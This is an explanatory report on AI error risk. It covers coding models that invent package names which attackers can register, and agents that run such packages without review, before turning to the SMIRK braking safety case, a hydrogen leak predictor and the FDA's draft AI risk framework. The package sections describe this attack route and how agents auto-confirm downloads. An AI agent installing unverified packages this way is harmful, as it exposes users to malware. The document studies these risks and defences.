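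### Error rates in 2024 and 2026

The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025). The researchers gave 16 models about 19,000 programming questions in each language, some from a question-and-answer site for programmers and some written by another model, which produced 576,000 code samples. They collected installation commands from the answers, asked each model which packages its code needed, and compared the names with the registries' lists. Any invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real, so the results are minimum estimates.

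Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Models | Share of named packages that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Open models, 2024 average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models, 2024 average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
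| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |

The one open model in the newer group has caught up with the commercial ones, but the lowest rate of invented packages has not fallen. Churilov did not test the strongest models available by late 2026, or agents that look packages up before naming them. Small models that people run on their own computers can still be much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Retrieving relevant information for the model before it answered cut this to 11.5%.

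Such rates are easy to overstate. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave figures about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as wrong when it referred to a Python package by a different name from the one in the registry.

A model could avoid the error by abstaining when it cannot identify a suitable package. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models abstain on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

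A model can have a high guessing rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong and left 9% unanswered or partly answered, so its guessing rate was roughly 12/21, or 57%. A model that knew 40% of the answers and had a guessing rate of 4% would get 2.4% of the questions wrong, but it would leave more than half without a full answer. The test measures factual recall and does not count invented packages, so a low guessing rate is a promising sign for a coding assistant, but the assistant still needs to be tested on code.

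### Why a rare error can be worse than a common one

Suppose two assistants each answer a million requests for code. Assistant A often invents packages but never repeats a name, while Assistant B rarely invents one but uses the same name every time it does.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invented package | 50,000 (5%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Different invented names | 50,000 | 1 |
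| Users an attacker can reach with one name | At most 1 | 1,000 |

Assistant B's error rate is one fiftieth of Assistant A's, but Assistant B is far more useful to an attacker. Assistant A's errors are nearly useless because an attacker can't know in advance which package name to register.

Real models produce both kinds of error. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led to an invented package and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The test repeated identical questions, so it probably overstates how often a name recurs when users word their requests differently.

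Evidence also suggests that most invented names are one-offs. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 47 invented names among 403 Python modules that newer models used, and concluded that these models tend to make isolated mistakes. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model.

The risk could still be serious despite those findings, because a few names can account for a large share of the errors. The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 different package names. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up less than 5% of the list but about 42% of all the times a model named a package that did not exist, based on Churilov's counts for each model.

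The expected-harm sum from the first section underestimates the harm here if its user treats errors as accidents. If attackers owned the 104 shared names, which make up about 5% of the invented names, around 42% of the errors would lead to malware. That is about nine times the share expected if they picked the same number of names at random. The figure would be somewhat lower in practice, because the registries' own rules block some of these names.

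An estimate for an error that someone can exploit should therefore start from the attacker's best choice:

expected harm = number of requests × frequency of the names an attacker would choose × chance that no check stops the package × harm from one malicious installation

A developer could halve a model's error rate by removing thousands of invented names that each appear only once, and leave this sum almost unchanged. Tests of coding assistants should therefore report both the overall error rate and how often the most common invented names recur.

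### An invented package in 237 repositories

People can also cause an error to recur by copying it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes an example he found. On 17 October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public software project. Skills are text files with instructions for AI agents on how to do a particular job. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Eriksen thinks a model merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

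Other programmers copied the project, apparently without checking the commands, and one version was translated into Japanese. 237 GitHub repositories (shared project folders) contained the instruction by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name himself.

Eriksen's package was empty and harmed nobody, but people or programs kept downloading it. A new package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automated scanners and copying services, and none after that. This one had about 74 on the first day and then one to four a day. Eriksen concluded that AI agents were following the skills' instructions. That is plausible, although people copying the command could produce the same download counts.

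Agents make this error more dangerous because they can act on it before a person notices. A programmer who gets a suggestion in a chat can look up the package first and see that a stranger published it last week. The tool that runs packages like react-codeshift also prompts for confirmation before downloading one, but an agent can confirm the download itself. Anyone who reviews the agent's work afterwards sees the package only after its code has run.

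In July 2026, *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, by Spira, Cohen and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, reported a related weakness. When asked to fetch popular repositories and skills by name, agents often requested ones that did not exist, in up to 85% of tests with repositories and up to 100% with skills. These are the worst results, and the researchers had deliberately included skills whose names were easy to get wrong. They published only harmless copies of the originals under the invented names, and tested malicious instructions only on their own computers.

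Agents made far fewer of these errors when they searched for the resource first, so Spira and colleagues recommend forcing a search before every download. Most of the companies they warned considered it someone else's problem. GitHub replied that letting people register available names is "expected behavior", and Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said the report fell outside their programmes for rewarding security findings. Google filed a bug report, and Cline, which makes a coding assistant, said it would consider adding warnings. For now, whoever runs the agent has to guard against these errors.

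### What attackers have done so far

Most of the known cases are demonstrations or attempts to keep attackers out. In the best-known early test, Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

| Invented names | Who registered them | What the packages contained |
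|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | Lanyado, as a test | Nothing harmful |
| react-codeshift | Eriksen, to keep attackers out | Nothing |
| Repositories and skills, July 2026 | Spira and colleagues, as a test | Harmless copies of the originals |
| 25 names from Churilov's study | Mostly unknown | Malware in one, nothing in two, 22 not inspected |

The last row is the best evidence of malicious use. Within roughly six months, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 invented names. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov does not report that anyone installed it, and nobody knows whether its publisher chose the name because AI models suggest it. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. The registries had removed it, but models still recommend the names.

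In April 2026, Churilov's list of package names that all five models had invented became public by mistake and stayed online for six months. Attackers could have used it, but people registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones. The comparison was small and could have detected only a large increase, from about 1% to more than 10%. It suggests that attackers were not rushing to exploit such lists in 2026, though the attack takes so few resources that this could change quickly.

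Many of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the problem. Lanyado worked for Lasso Security, Eriksen works for Aikido, and Trend Micro published Park's *Slopsquatting*, a brief on coding agents. Their findings can still be sound, and Eriksen says that what he found was not a major breach. But error rates vary widely between studies. In Lanyado's tests, GPT-4 invented 22.2% of the packages it named, more than five times the 4.05% that Spracklen and colleagues measured.

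### Exact checks as a substitute for accuracy

Training a model to invent fewer packages is one defence, but it can also make the model worse at writing code. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved in a standard coding test also fell, from 51% to 25%.

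Checking the package name outside the model avoids that trade-off. A simple program can check every time, at almost no cost, whether a package is on an approved list. Hospitals have no such list for checking which patients have sepsis. The common package checks differ in what they stop.

| Check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Names that nobody has registered | Names that an attacker has registered |
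| Approved list | Packages the organisation has not reviewed | Malicious code that the reviewers overlooked |
| Delay on new packages | Malware that someone detects during the delay | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
| Isolated installation | Access to passwords and other systems | Malicious code that later goes into the finished product |

Looking a package up in the registry gives the least protection, because it rejects only names that would have failed to install anyway and accepts names an attacker has registered. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen et al., 2025) notes that an attacker can also write convincing documentation for a fake package, so even a careful programmer who looks it up may be fooled.

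Methods that correct the model's output can have the same weakness. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that checks the package names in a model's answer and prompts the model to try again if one looks invented. *PackMonitor* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is generating the name, and is designed to eliminate invented packages entirely. If either method relies on a current list of every package in a public registry, that list will include any package an attacker has published there.

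An approved list is stronger because an attacker cannot add a name to it just by registering a package. Suppose an organisation's agents request a million packages a year, 4% of the names are invented, and attackers have registered 5% of those invented names. Without any check, the agents would install 2,000 malicious packages, and the other 38,000 invented names would fail to install. The model's developer would have to cut the error rate from 4% to 0.004% to reduce the malicious installations to two by improving the model alone. An approved list that lets through one malicious package in 1,000 would achieve the same result with the existing model.

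With the list, someone has to review every useful new package before agents can use it, which is why Spracklen and colleagues call the approach blunt. A delay takes less work. A company might refuse any package less than 30 days old, which gives the registries and security firms time to find malware, but it would need an exception for urgent security updates. Isolation instead reduces the harm a malicious package can do. If an agent installs packages on a temporary machine with no passwords and limited internet access, an attacker can steal little.

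These checks belong in the software that installs packages, where the agent cannot skip them. Telling the model to verify its own suggestions is much weaker, because the same model that made the error has to catch it. When Spracklen and colleagues had two models review their own package names and try again, the share of invented packages fell only from 16.1% to 13.0% for one and from 26.3% to 25.5% for the other.

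## A pedestrian braking system whose accuracy targets come from its hazards

A car can't use an approved list to check whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, so engineers have to decide how accurate the software itself must be. SMIRK, a research system for automatic emergency braking, is a good example of how they do this, because its developers published the code, the test data and the whole safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built and tested it. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against installing it in a real car.

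SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates how soon the car would hit them if nothing changed speed or direction. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network checks whether the detected object resembles those in the training images, and a few fixed rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

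### Starting from what could go wrong

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Engineers who use it first identify the harm the whole vehicle could do, then decide what the software must achieve.

The developers first defined a deliberately small operational design domain. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

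They then held a workshop and identified two hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking. If a car brakes for no reason on a real road, the car behind could crash into it.

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronic systems, has three scales for rating a hazard. Severity (1 to 3) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (1 to 4) is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability (1 to 3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm. The sum of the three ratings determines how strict the development process must be, from level A for a total of 7 to level D for a total of 10.

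| Hazard | Severity | Can the driver prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high | Usually, by braking |
| Ghost braking | High, possibly fatal | Hardly ever |

Borg and colleagues gave these ratings in words and did not rate exposure. If both hazards had the highest exposure rating, a missed pedestrian would score 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or level B. Ghost braking would score at least 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, or level C. Ghost braking is the less severe hazard, but it would need the stricter process because the driver can do so little about it.

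The rating for missed pedestrians looks lenient. Emergency braking matters most when the driver has not seen the pedestrian, and that driver cannot make up for the software's miss. A better reason to tolerate more misses is that ghost braking creates a new danger, while a miss leaves the pedestrian no worse off than if the car did not have SMIRK, provided drivers don't come to rely on the system.

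### Where the limits came from

The developers covered both hazards with one safety requirement, that the whole system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A neural network can't be tested directly against that requirement, so they translated it into measurable limits. They adapted many of these from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020).

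| What the limit covers | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | Inspired by a 2019 study by Henriksson and colleagues |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | The same study |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
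| Error in the pedestrian's position, within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | Faster processing would barely shorten the stopping distance |

The four-second trigger comes from an earlier braking system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so a limit that applies within 80 metres covers most of the decisions SMIRK has to make.

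The percentages have a weaker basis. Hawkins and colleagues give 93% only as an example, without deriving it. They say that decisions about how much risk is acceptable are usually based on the performance of an existing system, an existing standard, or the judgement of experts and users. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach 93% and that it braked properly in simulation. Their results are evidence that 93% is achievable and may be enough, but not that 90% would be too low or that 93% would be enough on a real road.

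### From errors per image to errors per encounter

The 7% miss rate applies to single images, and the camera takes ten a second. A car braking hard from 70 km/h on a dry road stops in about 27 metres. SMIRK therefore gets about 26 images between the four-second mark and the last point at which it can still stop in time, and it needs to detect the pedestrian in only one of them.

If misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.07^5, or about 1.7 in a million. But the same cause often affects every image of an encounter. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians wear dark clothing, and that the software misses them in 90% of images and everyone else in 2.6%, so that the average is still 7%.

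| Misses in a row | If errors are independent | If dark clothing causes most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.00017% | 3.0% |
| 12 | About 1 in 70 trillion | 1.4% |

Five misses in a row are more than 17,000 times as likely in the dark-clothing case, although a test that counted errors per image would give the same result for both cases.

SMIRK's misses also came in clusters. In the final test, the network alone missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Of the 152,395 five-image sequences, 201 contained more than one miss. If the misses had been independent, there would have been about three such sequences.

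Each extra image makes ghost braking more likely because it is another chance for a false detection. If the false detection rate is 0.1% per image and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in 26 images is 2.6%. Engineers can therefore tell little about either hazard from a per-image limit until they know how many images an encounter contains and how the system combines them. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) instead sets its criterion for each pedestrian over a whole sequence of images.

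*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a limit per image from a limit per encounter, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The calculation has four steps.

1. The safety assessment allows the software to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
2. The camera takes 12 images in the time available for a warning.
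3. The software confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of the 12, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. If p is the miss rate per image and misses are independent, the chance of failure is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

The chance of failure meets the target if p is at most about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which gives about 0.5 failures per 10,000 operations. Requiring six detections also prevents a single false detection from setting off a warning.

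The link between harm and accuracy is much clearer here than for SMIRK's 93%, but it still involves judgement. Dmitriev and colleagues, who first described the aircraft system, used a different formula, allowed a miss rate of 19% per image and required five detections to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, those settings would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can still use the formula to set the limit as long as they test the finished system on real sequences. That test is essential because misses can cluster. If poor light spoiled all 12 images of some signs and none of the others, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing 10% of signs, 500 times the target. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets the target would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

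Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the more basic objection that engineers developed methods such as fault trees, which Pai uses, for hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates. Software fails systematically, so the same conditions tend to produce the same failure until someone changes the design. A failure rate can still be useful, but it doesn't identify the design flaw to fix.

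Simulation is another way to set a limit. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that vary its field of view and detection probability. Counting the near-collisions for each combination shows how much accuracy the system needs, if the simulated encounters are realistic.

### What the final test found

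The developers used the simulator to generate images of eight human figures and five geometric shapes for training and testing SMIRK. The training images included two men and a woman. The final test used 208,884 images of three other figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) and two shapes, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the final test.

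| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With rejection of unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and SMIRK was easily fast enough. The network alone produced too many false detections. Rejecting unfamiliar objects solved that problem, but it pushed the share of sequences with more than one miss above the written limit of 1%. Borg and colleagues nevertheless report that SMIRK met this requirement, because their test compared the result with 3%, and they do not explain the difference.

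The second network rejects unfamiliar objects. It compresses the picture of a detected object into a small set of numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from them. It learned to do this on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. When that happens, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver and keeps rejecting the object for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can cause a long run of misses.

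Within 80 metres, rejection reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for each false detection removed. The test counted about half of the 330 as false only because the network had drawn a badly fitting box around a real child. Braking for those children would have been right, so the trade was even worse than it looks. *The missing link* (2021) recommends counting only the errors that can contribute to a particular hazard.

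The other half of the 330 were pyramids. The 0.21% rate understates this problem because about 96% of the images within 80 metres showed a pedestrian. In the 5,880 that didn't, the network alone mistook the object for a pedestrian nearly 3% of the time, but never did so with rejection.

### The construction worker in the average

Subgroup testing means calculating results separately for groups that engineers chose in advance. The table shows the share of images in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian.

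| Group | Images | Network alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Businesswoman | 69,291 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 69,301 | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Pedestrian at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |

Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.6% of images. The child's overall figures are worse because nearly all of the misses were at more than 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels and the limits do not apply.

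Pedestrians who were partly outside the image were a more serious problem. SMIRK missed 22% of them, about three times the 7% limit, and someone stepping into the road from the side may be partly out of view in the same way. These pedestrians made up only 0.5% of the images, so they barely affected the average. Borg and colleagues recorded the high miss rate as a known weakness rather than a failed requirement.

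SMIRK missed the construction worker in nearly 9% of the images that showed him within 50 metres. This is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures was 3.2%. Each figure acted out the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images showed him at that distance. Rejection caused 2,762 extra misses, all at that distance, and 2,546 of these were of him. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case.

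His work clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training images, so the second network treated him as unfamiliar. The network worked as intended, but it made SMIRK less likely to brake for road workers, who need to stand in the road more often than most people.

The developers also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked every time and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two encounters, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres ahead, and in one of these the car hardly slowed before impact. SMIRK had already braked at the first opportunity, so better detection would not have helped.

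The developers chose the 25 encounters from 2,430 possible combinations of settings such as distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. This is an efficient way to find faults, but it can miss a danger that arises only when three particular settings combine, such as a child who is close and running.

All of these results come from a simulator in which, apart from moving clouds, nothing appeared unless a script put it there. The tests for ghost braking used only simple shapes, whereas a real road has dogs, signposts and advertisements with pictures of people. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues stress that a simulator provides too few realistic examples of things that are not pedestrians.

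### Finding weak groups automatically

The final test used more than 200,000 images, but they showed only three people and were often taken a tenth of a second apart. The test can therefore show how well SMIRK recognises those three people, but it provides little evidence about anyone else. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for a group is below 7%, engineers would need 42 independent encounters without a miss. If they divided pedestrians by eight types of appearance, three distances and three degrees of visibility, they would have 72 groups and need about 3,000 encounters in total.

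Engineers may also fail to think of the group that matters. A clustering algorithm can find groups nobody has named, as in the study of chest X-rays in the first section. For driving software, a program can instead search for failures in the simulator. It varies the settings of an encounter, keeps the versions that come closest to a collision and varies those again. Borg and colleagues describe earlier research that combined such a search with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that identify the conditions where failures cluster. They did not run such a search on SMIRK but plan to try one.

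A search through many small groups will also find some on which the system looks weak only by chance. If the true miss rate is 7% everywhere and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 pedestrians, about 11 groups will still have a miss rate of 25% or more. Engineers should therefore test any suspicious group again on new data. They also shouldn't treat the share of failures in a search as an estimate of the failure rate on the road, since the program looks for failures on purpose.

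### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, another car industry standard, deals with systems that cause harm even though no part has broken. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour, such as the low sun in the Tesla crashes. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from the standard, in which software ignores a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

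Engineers can find triggering conditions by asking what in the system's surroundings could make each part perform badly. In SMIRK, a pedestrian at the edge of the image can do this to the first network, unusual clothing to the second, and a wet road to the brakes. If the system's response to a condition is unacceptable, the engineers change the design or exclude that condition from the operational design domain. They then test the system in varied situations to look for dangers nobody predicted, and add any they find to the list.

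Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. In two of the 25 encounters, SMIRK braked for a real pedestrian too late to prevent a collision, and its two listed hazards do not cover late braking separately. AMLAS cannot correct such an omission because it takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that even a credible set of requirements is very hard to write for software that makes complex decisions in an open environment. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so a developer needs to analyze those separately.

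SMIRK's developers worked from a draft of ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles and covers, among other things, whether training and test data include enough people of different sizes, ages and poses. A broader document on AI in safety-related systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft when Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) described it in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*.

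### A hydrogen system that keeps AI out of the safety function

Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen has no colour or smell and can burn once it makes up 4% of the air, so a leak in a closed space is dangerous. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration. The AI system estimates the size of a leak from early readings, predicts how the gas will spread and shows operators how uncertain the prediction is, so they may be able to stop the danger from building up.

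If the concentration reaches 4%, a separate emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. It uses conventional logic and does not depend on the AI's predictions. The AI therefore has "usage level D" in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. This level is for AI that is not part of the safety function and cannot interfere with it. A bad prediction may cause an unnecessary intervention or a missed chance to avoid a costly shutdown, but it does not prevent the shutdown.

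This design greatly reduces the accuracy the AI needs. The average error of its concentration forecasts was nearly twice the sensors' stated precision. An error of that size may be acceptable for an early warning, even if it would be too large for the only safeguard. The evidence is limited because the test data came from an experimental channel, not a ship.

SMIRK can't easily use the same design. A hydrogen sensor measures the danger directly, but a radar can't reliably tell a person from a harmless object. A simple backup that braked for every object the radar detected would miss fewer pedestrians but cause far more ghost braking.

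The hydrogen shutdown does not rely on the AI model, but in this design both use the same sensor readings. If a faulty sensor reports clean air, the AI may predict no danger and the shutdown may not start. Giving the shutdown its own sensors would remove this shared weakness.

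## The US drug regulator's test of influence and consequence

The hydrogen system can tolerate fairly large errors because a separate shutdown does not depend on its predictions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar reasoning to AI that supports decisions about drugs. Under its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a company rates how much a decision depends on the AI's output and how bad a wrong decision would be. Together, the ratings determine how much evidence the company needs to show that its model is good enough.

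The draft covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, at any stage from animal studies to manufacturing. It excludes AI that companies use to discover drugs or save office work. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

The January 2025 draft is not binding. The FDA asked how well it matched industry's experience and requested comments by 7 April 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* still listed the draft as awaiting finalisation. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drafts its drug centre planned for the year, includes one on AI in drug manufacturing but no revision of the January 2025 draft.

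Progress may be slow because the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact, calls the leadership of the agency's AI work "unclear" in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

### Seven steps from a question to a judgement

The draft sets out seven steps for a company that wants to rely on a model.

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
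2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk, in the third step, combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, including the severity and probability of the harm. The company rates decision consequence without considering how it will use the model, so adding a human reviewer or a second test affects model influence but doesn't lower the decision consequence rating.

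In the expected-harm sum from the first section, model influence corresponds roughly to the chance that no check catches an error, and decision consequence to the severity of the harm. The rating excludes the model's error rate because the rating is used to decide how strictly to limit that error rate.

The FDA took these ideas from ASME V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for computer models of medical devices. It covers physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress on an artificial heart valve. Engineers build these models from known equations and can compare their predictions with laboratory measurements. The FDA adopted the standard's approach to defining the question, the context of use and the model risk. It added recommendations about training and test data because an AI model's performance depends heavily on the examples it learned from.

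### A risky drug and a half-empty vial

The draft applies the first three steps to two imaginary cases. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. Every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the results showed that some had a low risk of the reaction. The company wants a model to identify such people from laboratory values and other data collected before treatment, so that they can go home after the dose.

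Drug B is an injectable drug that comes in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. If a vial contains too little, a nurse may be unable to draw up a full dose, or may combine the contents of several vials to make up the dose. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing the batch.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
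|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Measurements of a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequence is high in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the sample measurements. The company testing Drug A could likewise lower its risk rating to medium by adding other evidence, such as a blood test a few hours after the dose, even though the reaction would be just as dangerous.

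### What the rating changes

The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for everything on a long list, including how the model works, where its training data came from, who labelled the data and how the company tested the model. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance criteria.

Some recommendations address problems described in earlier sections. Test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, for example by coming from a different clinical trial. The company should report every performance figure with a confidence interval and explain why its test data suit the conditions where it will use the model. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

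If the evidence is too weak for the model's risk, the company can add evidence from other sources, test more rigorously, train on more data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or build a different kind of model. It can also restrict or abandon that use of the model.

A model that stays in use needs further checks because conditions change. If Drug B's manufacturer switched to darker glass, for example, the system might misjudge fill levels it used to read correctly. The FDA recommends that companies monitor performance continually, base the frequency of checks on the risk, and repeat parts of the original assessment after a significant change.

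### From a rating to an accuracy limit

The draft calls for strict criteria when a company rates its model as high-risk, but it gives no accuracy figure, so the company can't tell whether 95% would be enough. A single figure for everything the draft covers would make little sense, because a model that reads fill levels and one that predicts a fatal reaction need different limits. The company therefore has to derive a limit from the harm an error could cause, as engineers do for the aircraft system in the previous section.

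For Drug A, the most serious error is rating someone as low-risk who then has the reaction. Suppose the company and the FDA agree that at most one in 1,000 participants the model rates as low-risk may have the reaction at home. By the rule of three, to support that limit with 95% confidence, the company needs test data on about 3,000 participants rated low-risk, none of whom had the reaction.

The earlier trials are useful test data because everyone stayed in hospital, so the company knows who had the reaction, including those the model would have sent home. But early trials are often small, and the company can't test the model on participants whose data it used for training. If 300 low-risk participants remain and none had the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, ten times the limit.

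Other evidence can close part of that gap. The table shows how the requirement changes if a check catches some of the model's errors before participants leave. The share caught in each case is invented.

| Check before a participant goes home | Errors it catches | Error rate the model may have | Low-risk test participants needed, with no reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
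| A doctor reviews the same data | 10% | 0.11% | 2,700 |
| A blood test after the dose | 80% | 0.50% | 600 |

If the blood test catches 80% of the model's errors, the company can test the model on 600 participants instead of 3,000, so the FDA is right to let other evidence lower the rating. The company would also need evidence that the blood test catches that many errors. The doctor's review barely helps, because a doctor who sees only the model's data is not an independent check.

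### When the rating is too low

A company might still rate the model's influence as medium or low if it describes the doctor's review as a second source of evidence. The same problem arose with the witnesses in the face recognition cases.

Testing the person and the model together, as the FDA advises, should reveal a review that catches no errors. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), by the European Medicines Agency and the FDA, also recommends assessing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. But the company rates influence in step three, before it plans its tests in step four, and a lower rating justifies less testing. A company that lowers the rating because a person reviews the model's output could therefore test too little to discover that the review is ineffective. To avoid this, it should rate influence as high until it has measured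 how many of the model's errors the reviewer catches.

Even an independent check may cover only some errors. The draft rates the influence of Drug B's vial inspection as low because the manufacturer measures a sample from each batch, but it doesn't give the sample size. If the manufacturer measured 50 vials from a batch of 10,000, the other 9,950 would go unmeasured.

| Underfilled vials in the batch | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
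|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 99.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 40% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 5% |

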